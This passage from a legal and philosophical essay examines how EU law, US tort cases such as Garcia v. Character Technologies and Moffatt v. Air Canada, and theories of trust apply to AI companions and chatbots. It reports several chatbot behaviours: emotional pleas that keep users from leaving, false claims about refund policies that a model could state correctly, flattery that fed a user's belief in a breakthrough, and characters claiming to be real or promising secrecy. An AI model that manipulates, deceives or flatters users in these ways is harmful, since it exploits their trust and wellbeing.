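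The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative". Franklin and colleagues interpreted the same phrase in a June 2023 draft using three of Carroll and colleagues' axes: incentives, intent and covertness. They treat covertness as a useful but unreliable sign of manipulation, because guilt trips can work openly.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret "purposefully" largely without regard to what the designers wanted. They explain that a system can learn manipulative techniques because its training data contains many examples, or because manipulation earns approval when people rate its answers. Either route, imitation or reward, could have produced the plea. The prohibition can apply to such a system even if no one at the company intended it to manipulate. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a company could object that this reading gives the word "purposefully" little effect.

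The phrase "objective or effect" supports the Commission's reading, because a company can breach the rule through an effect it did not intend. The Act's introductory recitals also state that a company need not intend significant harm to breach the rule. They make some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee. An AI companion company would struggle to rely on this allowance, since it controls how its system is trained.

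#### Significant harm

The woman's loss of twenty minutes is very unlikely to count as significant harm, which the recitals link to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Under the recitals, harm can also accumulate over time, so a regulator could examine months of pleas together. It would need evidence that the pleas had contributed to something serious, such as compulsive use, illness or heavy spending.

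The Commission's guidelines give the example of a companion app that uses human-like behaviour and emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourage addiction-like use, which could lead to harm as serious as suicidal behaviour. The guidelines do not treat a warm, human-like manner as manipulative in itself. The recitals also protect common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. If the pleas were aggressive under the Directive, the firm would lose that protection, but a regulator would still have to prove the harm.

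The false refund and the sponsored book would almost certainly fall outside Article 5 too, because the price of headphones or a novel is not a significant loss for most people.

#### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The prohibition also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique. If the user in the goodbye case were fifteen, a regulator could rely on her age, but it would be harder to show that a lonely adult has one of the listed vulnerabilities.

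Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that breach them have faced fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but left these two prohibitions unchanged.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

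The Commission's proposal would carry over the Directive's rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones on manipulative interfaces, addictive design, influencers, personalised pricing and subscriptions. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state and replace 27 sets of national rules. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the main reason for this change is that the Commission wants to investigate some large cross-border cases itself, and it can enforce only rules that apply directly. It could then fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

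As of mid-November 2026, neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the proposal. The new rules would apply twelve months after the law entered into force, so they are unlikely to help companion app users soon.

Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that the Directive covers. The new rule would apply to any trader with an online interface. A firm that offers AI companions might argue that the character's sentences are content rather than part of the interface. This distinction is weak for a product that consists mostly of conversation, but a court would probably have to decide.

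Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that a further rule would let adults switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen," to encourage compulsive use. Because foreseeability would be enough, a firm could not avoid the rule by saying that its system had learned to plead on its own. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that a draft journalists saw shortly before publication also covered AI systems that prolong interaction by simulating a relationship. This describes the goodbye case almost exactly.

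Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the proposal and a recent bill on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, objects to the category, arguing that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. This criticism has some force against the word "addictive" but much less against a rule about pleas to stay, because a regulator can object to pressure without diagnosing anyone with a disorder.

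*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. For example, a user who finds the pleas annoying will use an off switch, but one who stays because she feels responsible for the character may think it would be cruel to switch off its sadness. Requiring firms to turn such features off by default would protect more people.

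Domínguez de Olazábal also reports that the Commission, in its impact assessment, expects the measures to prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. The Commission therefore counts time as a loss when it adds up the effects on millions of people. This supports treating the pleas as a consumer problem, but it would not make one woman's loss of twenty minutes a significant harm under the AI Act.

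### Do the rules fit harms that build up over a relationship?

Several scholars argue that EU law is poorly suited to companion apps. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, say that the AI Act fits badly with the timing, intent and relational character of the harm. They emphasise "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop as a person uses a product. The woman in the goodbye case may have had no unusual weakness when she installed the app, but she became easier to influence because she grew fond of the character. The law's lists of vulnerable people mostly describe characteristics that people have before they start using a product.

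| Rule | Grounds of vulnerability | Would a lonely adult qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Mental or physical infirmity, age, credulity | Not for loneliness alone |
| AI Act, June 2023 draft | Personality traits, social or economic situation, age, physical or mental ability | Possibly, if the system exploited a personality trait |
| AI Act as enacted | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Doubtful |
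| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Perhaps, for example after a bereavement |

The proposed wording is the most promising because, as Sibony and colleagues note, it recognises that personal circumstances can make consumers vulnerable. However, ordinary affection for a character is hardly a grave circumstance, so the wording would still leave out many users who are attached to one.

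In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but doubts that it will prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling the user that they are talking to an AI would not solve this, and Krook cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust. Part of the difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused the harm, because a regulator would have to separate its influence from everything else that happened to the user in those months, and would rarely find a single decision that was responsible.

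Franklin and colleagues identify a related gap. The Act prohibits distorting behaviour, but a system can change what people want long before it changes what they do. For example, a companion might gradually lead a man to prefer its company to his friends'. He would later stay in every evening without the companion having to plead with him, and he would say that he was doing what he wanted. Franklin and colleagues recommend that the Act cover preferences too. This would close the gap, but courts would have to distinguish distorted preferences from the ordinary changes that any friendship brings.

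Defenders of the existing rules can answer that the provisions on aggressive practices already cover exploiting a consumer's emotional attachment. Undue influence requires a position of power and pressure, and does not depend on a person's age or health. A firm that has made itself important to someone's emotional life arguably has such power, even if that person was not vulnerable beforehand. The Directive also does not require significant harm, so a regulator could act against repeated pleas before anyone became ill. Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies made a more general version of this argument when they opposed the Digital Fairness Act. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* finds that the companies' argument has "surface appeal", since existing laws cover some of the proposal's goals.

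The reply is convincing for the goodbye case if the pleas are persistent and staying counts as a transactional decision. It is weaker when a firm exploits a particular misfortune. Under the Directive, courts must consider whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". If a user tells the character about her divorce and it later uses this to keep her talking, the information is on the firm's servers, but perhaps nobody at the firm knows it. A court would have to decide whether the firm was aware of it, which is the problem of attribution again. The reply also barely applies to Krook's example, where the chatbot may never apply pressure.

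The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would bar companion apps open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) calls this a shift from regulating what AI systems say to regulating how they interact, but asks how a firm could test for a dependency that appears only over time. De Freitas and colleagues' audit suggests that a firm could test its app's replies to goodbyes within an afternoon, but finding out whether a teenager has begun to depend on a character would take months of observation, which raises its own privacy problems.

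The rules on pressure do not fit the case of the changed companion, because the firm is not trying to make the man decide anything. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 is more useful to him. It lets a firm change a continuing digital service only if the contract gives a valid reason and the firm clearly informs the user. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, he can generally end the contract without charge within thirty days. He loses this right if the firm lets him keep the old version at no extra cost and it still works as promised, though he would probably much prefer to keep it.

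## Tort claims: deceit, negligence and defective design

A customer can bring a tort claim without a regulator's help, but she has to prove her loss and what caused it. The three kinds of claim that matter most for chatbots differ in what she must prove about the firm's state of mind.

| Claim | What the customer must prove | Where an AI system causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | A false statement, scienter, an intention that she act on it, reliance and loss | Perhaps nobody knew about the statement |
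| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | It is unclear how much testing amounts to reasonable care |
| Defective design | A product, a defect in its design and an injury that the defect caused | The harm comes through words, which courts do not usually treat as products |

### Deceit

The customer in the false refund case can show a false statement, reliance and a loss, but probably not scienter. She might point out that *Derry v Peek* covers statements made "without belief" in their truth, and that nobody at the shop believed the chatbot's answer. The shop would reply that this phrase applies to a speaker who is aware of making the statement, and nobody there knew what the chatbot had told her. Her claim would be stronger if the shop had already received dozens of complaints about the same invented policy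 and left the chatbot running, because that could be recklessness.

Several models in KnownLieBench made false claims about refund rules that they could state correctly. An employee who did the same to a customer would probably have committed deceit, and the employer would normally be liable. A language model cannot commit a tort, so the company cannot be vicariously liable for the model's false claims. The customer would have to prove scienter in the people who wrote the prompt or ran the tests, or persuade the court to attribute the system's functional intent to the company. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to fraud claims by replacing staff who lie to customers with a model that makes the same false claims. Ayres and Balkin want the law to prevent this result.

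In the sponsored book case, people at the firm did know about the payment, but the assistant never mentioned it. Silence usually counts as deceit only if the speaker has a duty to disclose or has told a misleading half-truth. The reader would have to argue that a recommendation implies impartiality, and she would again struggle to show a loss.

Allan Brooks could more easily show reliance and a financial loss, because he paid for a ChatGPT subscription after the chatbot told him he was close to a major mathematical discovery. He would still need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was telling users such things, or did not care whether they were true.

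### Negligent misrepresentation and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A claim for negligent misrepresentation avoids most of these problems because carelessness is enough. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), applied it to facts very similar to those of the false refund case. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused a partial refund. One of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

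Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (It seems to have added up the original fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt ten dollars.)

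*Moffatt* persuasively rejects the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own mistakes, but it is a weak precedent. It is a small-claims decision in which neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or how it had checked it, and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how thoroughly a company must test a language model. A better-prepared company could bring evidence of its tests, but it would still have to explain why those tests missed a chatbot answer that contradicted the company's own refund page.

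The customer with the headphones would have a good claim on the same reasoning, but the amount is less certain. The tribunal said that damages are generally the difference between the price paid and the market value at the time of sale, which is zero if the headphones were worth what she paid. It also stated a broader principle, that damages should put the claimant in the position she would have been in without the false statement. The customer would do better to rely on that principle, because without the false statement she would have kept her money.

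Wrong advice can also cause physical injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His loss is far more serious than Moffatt's, but his reliance may be harder to defend, because people have more obvious reason to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's fares than to use a general-purpose assistant in place of a doctor.

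### Defective design and the case for product liability

In strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under one, the plaintiff shows that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under the other, she shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Neither test requires proof that anyone wanted to cause harm, which makes these claims attractive to plaintiffs when a firm says its system learned a behaviour that nobody chose.

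*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whose teenage son died by suicide, rely on the consumer expectations test. They also have an argument about alternative designs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If so, a safer design may have been easy to adopt. OpenAI could answer that refusing to reproduce a song is simpler than assessing a conversation with someone in distress, and that ending the conversation may leave that person without help.

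The legal scholar Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* for applying product liability to companion apps generally. She says that firms design these apps to maximise profit by encouraging engagement and dependence, and that the most vulnerable users are the most likely to suffer. An app designed to foster dependence and addiction could therefore have a design defect. A firm that knows its app harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. She thinks courts could develop standards gradually, giving firms a reason to design safer products without depriving users of the apps' benefits.

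People also spend a long time with products they enjoy, so long sessions are not evidence of a defect. Comparing a product with alternative designs helps show whether it is defective. The friendly goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues tested is a safer design than a manipulative reply. It costs almost nothing and removes only the pressure to stay.

Gordon-Tapiero hopes standards will develop gradually, but that also depends on courts reaching judgments, and companies can settle the cases most likely to produce them. If a court accepted warnings as sufficient, users who are already attached to a character would have little protection.

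### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most detailed court ruling on these questions is the May 2025 order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. The court therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

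#### What Garcia alleged

According to the complaint, Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children aged twelve and over. He talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were sexual, and one character asked him to stay loyal to her and ignore other women. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and left his school basketball team. He began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. In his journal he wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

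A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away. Five days later he found the phone and told the character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to do so, and he died shortly afterwards.

Garcia also complained about the app's design. Its characters stuttered, appeared to type and often insisted that they were real people. Some presented themselves as therapists. The company did not verify users' ages, and users could not exclude indecent content.

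#### Which claims survived

| Claim | Result | Court's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Continued | The claims could concern the app's design, not only the ideas in it |
| Negligence | Continued | Releasing the app allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence through breach of a statute on sexual conduct towards minors | Continued | Both sides had offered only conclusory arguments on whether the chats simulated sexual activity |
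| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Continued | She alleged that her son believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | It was too early to decide whether access to the app was adequate payment for his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough in law, and was not directed at Garcia |

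The wrongful death claim also continued. The court allowed the claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had aided Character Technologies, because Garcia alleged that the model originated at Google and depended on Google's computing services. The court let the founders renew their objection to its jurisdiction over them after 90 days.

Garcia's negligence claim survived on the general rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it. She had argued that the company had a special relationship with her son because it controlled the app, but the court found no authority for this, since the usual examples involve custody of a person, as when a hospital confines a patient. The court therefore did not hold that a companion company owes its users a special duty because they trust it.

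#### Product and speech

Courts do not usually treat ideas, words or images as products. In earlier cases, they refused to hold game makers strictly liable for violence a game allegedly inspired. But a Florida court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a plaintiff claimed its design distracted a driver. The *Garcia* court adopted this distinction and held that Character.AI was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

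The missing age checks clearly concern design. A character's stutter is harder to classify, because the company designed it but users experience it as words. The plea in the goodbye case raises the same problem. A plaintiff would do best to challenge the training for longer sessions, which is a design decision, and use the plea as evidence of that training's effects.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. The court let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. It said the defendants had compared their characters with those in video games without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The court drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a human has made an expressive choice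 when a platform leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

Under this reasoning, a firm that defends itself against deceit by saying that nobody chose the plea cannot easily claim that the plea expresses something it wanted to say. However, users can value a text whatever its origin, so their right to receive it is a stronger argument than the firm's right to speak. The free speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the court's analysis cursory. The analysis is certainly unfinished. Gervais and Nay note that the district court refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal, so an appeal court has not had a chance to improve it.

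#### Settlement

On 7 January 2026, the parties in *Garcia* told the court they had settled in principle. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the settlement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed *Garcia* but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The University of Florida paper *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* later reported that the settlement was still not final and the court had extended the deadline.

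The order was less decisive than some commentary suggests. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, describes "multiple important holdings" and says that the court rejected the First Amendment argument, but the court only declined to end the case early on that ground, and the company remained free to raise the argument again. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reports that the journalist Aaron Mak called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman more cautiously suggested that such early wins might offer plaintiffs "false hope". His caution seems right, since one trial court's ruling on a complaint does not bind other courts. But the order made it harder for companies to assume that they could end such cases before having to disclose internal documents.

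### Other private suits

As of early December 2026, no private suit over injuries from a chatbot's conversations appears to have reached a trial verdict or an appeal ruling. The largest group of cases is in California, where a judge agreed in February to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI. He paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them personally, for instance by reinforcing their delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), though MLex calls all the cases wrongful death suits. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists cases including *Raine* and *Brooks v. OpenAI*, apparently Allan Brooks's own suit.

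In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had requested the dismissal or pause because his mother's estate had also sued in state court, but the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

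Courts can also act before a case is decided. In the same month, a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Such an order may help someone in danger more than damages awarded years later.

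Plaintiffs continue to file new cases. In March, a father sued Google, blaming its Gemini chatbot for his adult son's suicide (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

### The main defences

#### Free speech and third-party content

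A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the free speech question that *Garcia* left open. A woman whose husband died says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. The worry that fear of liability will make chatbots withhold useful information is a stronger objection to suits over particular sentences than to suits over a design choice, such as a missing age check.

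Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for content that other people provide. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can generally sue the man but not the network. A chatbot's answer does not fit this pattern well, because the company's own system composes it. The statute also does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating the content. A company could argue that its model learned from other people's writing or that a user wrote the prompt, but neither means that someone else wrote the answer.

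Character.AI has a somewhat better section 230 argument for characters that its users create, but Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The *Garcia* order does not discuss section 230, though social media cases suggest how courts may approach design claims. In a state suit against TikTok, a California judge tentatively ruled in February 2026 that section 230 did not bar claims about addictive features (Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)).

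#### User choice and causation

Companies can also argue that the user made his own decision. Courts have often treated suicide or a deliberate crime as a choice that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the harm. OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida State University case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

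This defence is strongest when a competent adult uses a chatbot as one source among many. It is weaker when the plaintiff says the product impaired the judgement the company is relying on, and weaker still when the user is a child. A company cannot fairly train a system to influence people's choices and then treat those choices as wholly independent of it. But a plaintiff still has to prove that the system influenced her, and an experiment showing that a message affects people on average is not enough to prove this.

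Evidence of causation is usually mixed. A depressed teenager may talk to a chatbot because he is depressed, and the conversations may make him worse. Complete chat logs record both sides of those conversations, which is more than investigators normally have when friends talk, but they cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what happened, and under Florida law she loses if she already knew the risks.

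### Harms that tort does not compensate

All of the prominent suits involve death, serious illness or large disruptions to someone's life. Courts limit negligence claims for distress or financial loss without physical injury or property damage, because distress is common and hard to verify and financial losses can spread to many people. Similar limits apply to claims over defective products, so a buyer whose only complaint is disappointment with the product usually has to rely on contract law.

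In the goodbye case, the woman could probably identify a safer design, but a court would not award damages for twenty minutes of conversation. She would also find it hard to sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The *Garcia* court said that in Florida such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and cited a decision that even sexually explicit comments and invitations were not enough. A character's remark about being lonely is much milder. If she developed insomnia and a diagnosed illness after months of pleas, she would have a recognised injury, but would still have to prove that the pleas caused it.

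Unjust enrichment may fit better in one respect, because it concerns the firm's gain rather than the user's loss. Garcia's claim survived partly because she disputed that a contract existed and, since her son was a minor, disaffirmed any he had made. An adult who accepted the terms of service would have more difficulty, because Florida courts do not allow this claim where an express contract covers the same subject. The firm's profit from one evening's extra conversation would also be a few cents at most.

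Small losses can still add up across many users. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, raises this concern about advertising in companion conversations and proposes banning undisclosed promotion there. If the ban extended to ordinary assistants, it would also protect the reader in the sponsored book case without requiring her to prove that she would have preferred another novel.

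The man whose AI companion was changed may suffer much more than either woman. Figueroa mentions a group of women in China who suffered psychological distress when a popular "boyfriend app" closed in 2023. But the man has no false statement to sue over, and an update to a character's personality is unlikely to count as outrageous conduct. His distress alone would rarely support a negligence claim.

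Courts could extend the law to cover him, since a firm that encourages attachment can foresee grief when it withdraws the character. But a general duty not to cause such grief would make it risky to close any online game or companion app, even for a firm that had treated its users honestly. It could also conflict with the duty that Garcia wanted the court to recognise, because a firm might be sued by an injured user's family if it kept a dangerous character unchanged, and by users who missed the old version if it made the character safer. Damages for distress would not distinguish well between a firm that changed a character carefully, with notice and a good reason, and one that did it overnight to save money.

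## Betrayal of trust as a wrong in its own right

Tort law offers little to the man in the changed companion case. He might tell a friend that the company had betrayed him, without mentioning lies or money. Whether it did depends on whether he trusted anyone or only relied on a product that stopped working the way he liked.

### Trust and reliance

Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be annoyed when it fails, but the clock has not wronged her. If a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she has a complaint against him. Most philosophers explain the difference by saying that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is.

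*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, argues that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill. It describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were depending on his routine and not on his goodwill. Someone who trusts usually leaves a thing she values in another person's care and lets him judge how to look after it. She need not have decided to do so. Baier's later reply to a critic, *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), adds that the possibility of betrayal need never cross her mind.

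Critics object that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. Richard Holton also pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting him. Holton's own view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, is that trusting someone means treating him as a person responsible for his actions and being ready to feel betrayed if he fails. This explains why nobody trusts an alarm clock, but it doesn't explain when feeling betrayed is justified. Katherine Hawley imagines a partner who has come to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He sees her as a responsible person, but he knows she doesn't want dinner to be a matter of trust between them, so he has no reason to feel betrayed if she stops cooking.

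Hawley concludes that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she is committed to doing it and will do it. The commitment can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a job, and her motive for keeping it doesn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* recounts another of Hawley's examples, in which someone reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague who counts on the leftovers relies on her without trusting her, because she never committed to bringing them.

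Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample to Hawley's account. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and felt betrayed when they followed it. The account may therefore miss some kinds of trust. But it is more practical than Baier's for commercial products, because investigators can look for a commitment in what a firm advertises and builds, whereas a company's goodwill is hard to identify.

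### What betrayal requires

Not every breach of trust is a betrayal. Baier wrote only that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that later philosophers have overlooked the difference between the two. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, but one who sends the promised article to a rival journal may betray the editor. On this view, betrayal is a breach of loyalty. Loyalty means staying on someone's side against a competitor, in a relationship partly defined by that commitment.

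Together, these accounts suggest that betrayal requires someone capable of making a commitment, another person who relies on that commitment, and a failure to keep it that is the first party's responsibility. If betrayal is always disloyalty, the failure must also favour someone else at the trusting person's expense. A companion firm that sold a user's confessions to advertisers would meet this condition. If the firm lost the user's chat history through a server fault, it would have let the user down without being disloyal.

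Betrayal therefore differs from fraud in several ways.

| Question | Fraud | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Must there be a false statement? | Yes | No, since a friend can betray a secret by repeating it accurately |
| Must the victim suffer a loss? | Yes | No, since the secret may never do any damage |
| Does the history of the relationship matter? | Mainly as evidence of why the victim believed the statement | Yes, since a stranger who did the same thing might not betray anyone |
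| What would repair it? | Usually money or cancelling the contract | Acknowledgement by the person responsible, and better conduct afterwards |

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* uses a bank robbery to illustrate the importance of history. A getaway driver who tells the police about the plan betrays the gang. A passer-by who promises to keep quiet and then tells the police breaks the gang's trust but does not betray them, because he was never one of them.

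The same conduct can be both fraud and betrayal. A Startup Daily article compares the grief of Replika users with that of online romance scam victims, whose grief at losing the supposed partner often outweighs their anger about the money. A refund would compensate these victims for the fraud but do little about their grief. In the false refund case, by contrast, the customer's only relationship with the shop is the purchase, so a refund would settle most of her complaint.

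### Who could betray the user?

#### The system

The man may feel that the character itself has betrayed him. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can trust only things that have wills, though she allowed that some of these might be artificial. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as saying that people can rely on machinery but not trust it. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) concludes that generative AI is neither a moral agent nor a true friend. A system may have functional intent, in that it chooses replies because they keep the user talking, but this does not show that it can make a commitment and answer for breaking it.

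Even if future systems could make commitments, the character would be the wrong party to blame in the changed companion case. The firm decided to change the character's personality, and the character had no say.

#### The firm

Jones included firms among the things that have wills. Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that an account of trust based on commitments can preserve the distinction. This seems right for companies, which routinely make commitments in contracts and advertisements.

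A harder problem is that the man may never have thought about the firm. Lange compares the situation to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides beneath Roxane's balcony and feeds Christian the words that win her love. Roxane's feelings are for Christian, and Lange argues that Cyrano does not take Christian's place by writing the words. Similarly, the firm determines how the character behaves, but the user trusts the character.

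Baier's account can avoid this problem because it allows for unconscious trust. When the man tells the character about his failing marriage, the firm stores his words on its servers and controls who sees them. It also controls whether the character remains available. He has left two things he values in the firm's care, even if all his affection is for the character.

#### No one

On a more sceptical view, the man was only relying on a machine. Lange accepts this about office software, whose failures disappoint users but do not wrong them. He also excludes calculators and ordinary customer service chatbots, which do not invite sustained emotional investment. If companion apps belong in the same category, the man's sense of betrayal is an understandable mistake. To show that he is not mistaken, his defenders need to identify something the firm did that created a commitment to him.

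### Can a product's design commit its maker?

Lange argues that a person can have obligations to someone without having made a formal promise, using the example of a financial adviser. Over several months, the adviser gives a client such attentive, personal help that she tells him about her fears and her family and comes to depend on him. He cannot then excuse himself by saying that he never formally promised anything. If he was following his employer's scripts for building intimacy, the employer has obligations to the client too, because it designed the system that made her depend on him, knew it would have this effect and profited from it. A company that sells AI companions does much the same with a warm persona that remembers what users say.

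The underlying principle is that someone who deliberately leads another person to rely on an expectation has obligations regarding it. In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) called it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. Lange's paper on fiduciary duties similarly argues that a firm can, through a product's design, undertake to act for its users even if its contract denies this.

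There is good evidence that some companies encourage such trust. Lott and Hasselberger quote Replika's website, which offered users "an empathetic friend" and published a testimonial from someone who had found "a positive and helpful companion for life". The products also invite trust. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues drew on the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, and test conversations with Character.AI personas. They found chatbots continually assuring users, "I promise I won't judge you or tell anyone."

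A character that promises to keep a user's secrets cannot guarantee it, because the firm controls what happens to the conversation. If the firm used those secrets to target advertising, which Hiniker and colleagues identify as a possible source of income, it would clearly break the promise. If its staff knew that characters made such promises, the fact that nobody there had written this one would be a poor excuse.

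#### The fake friend dilemma

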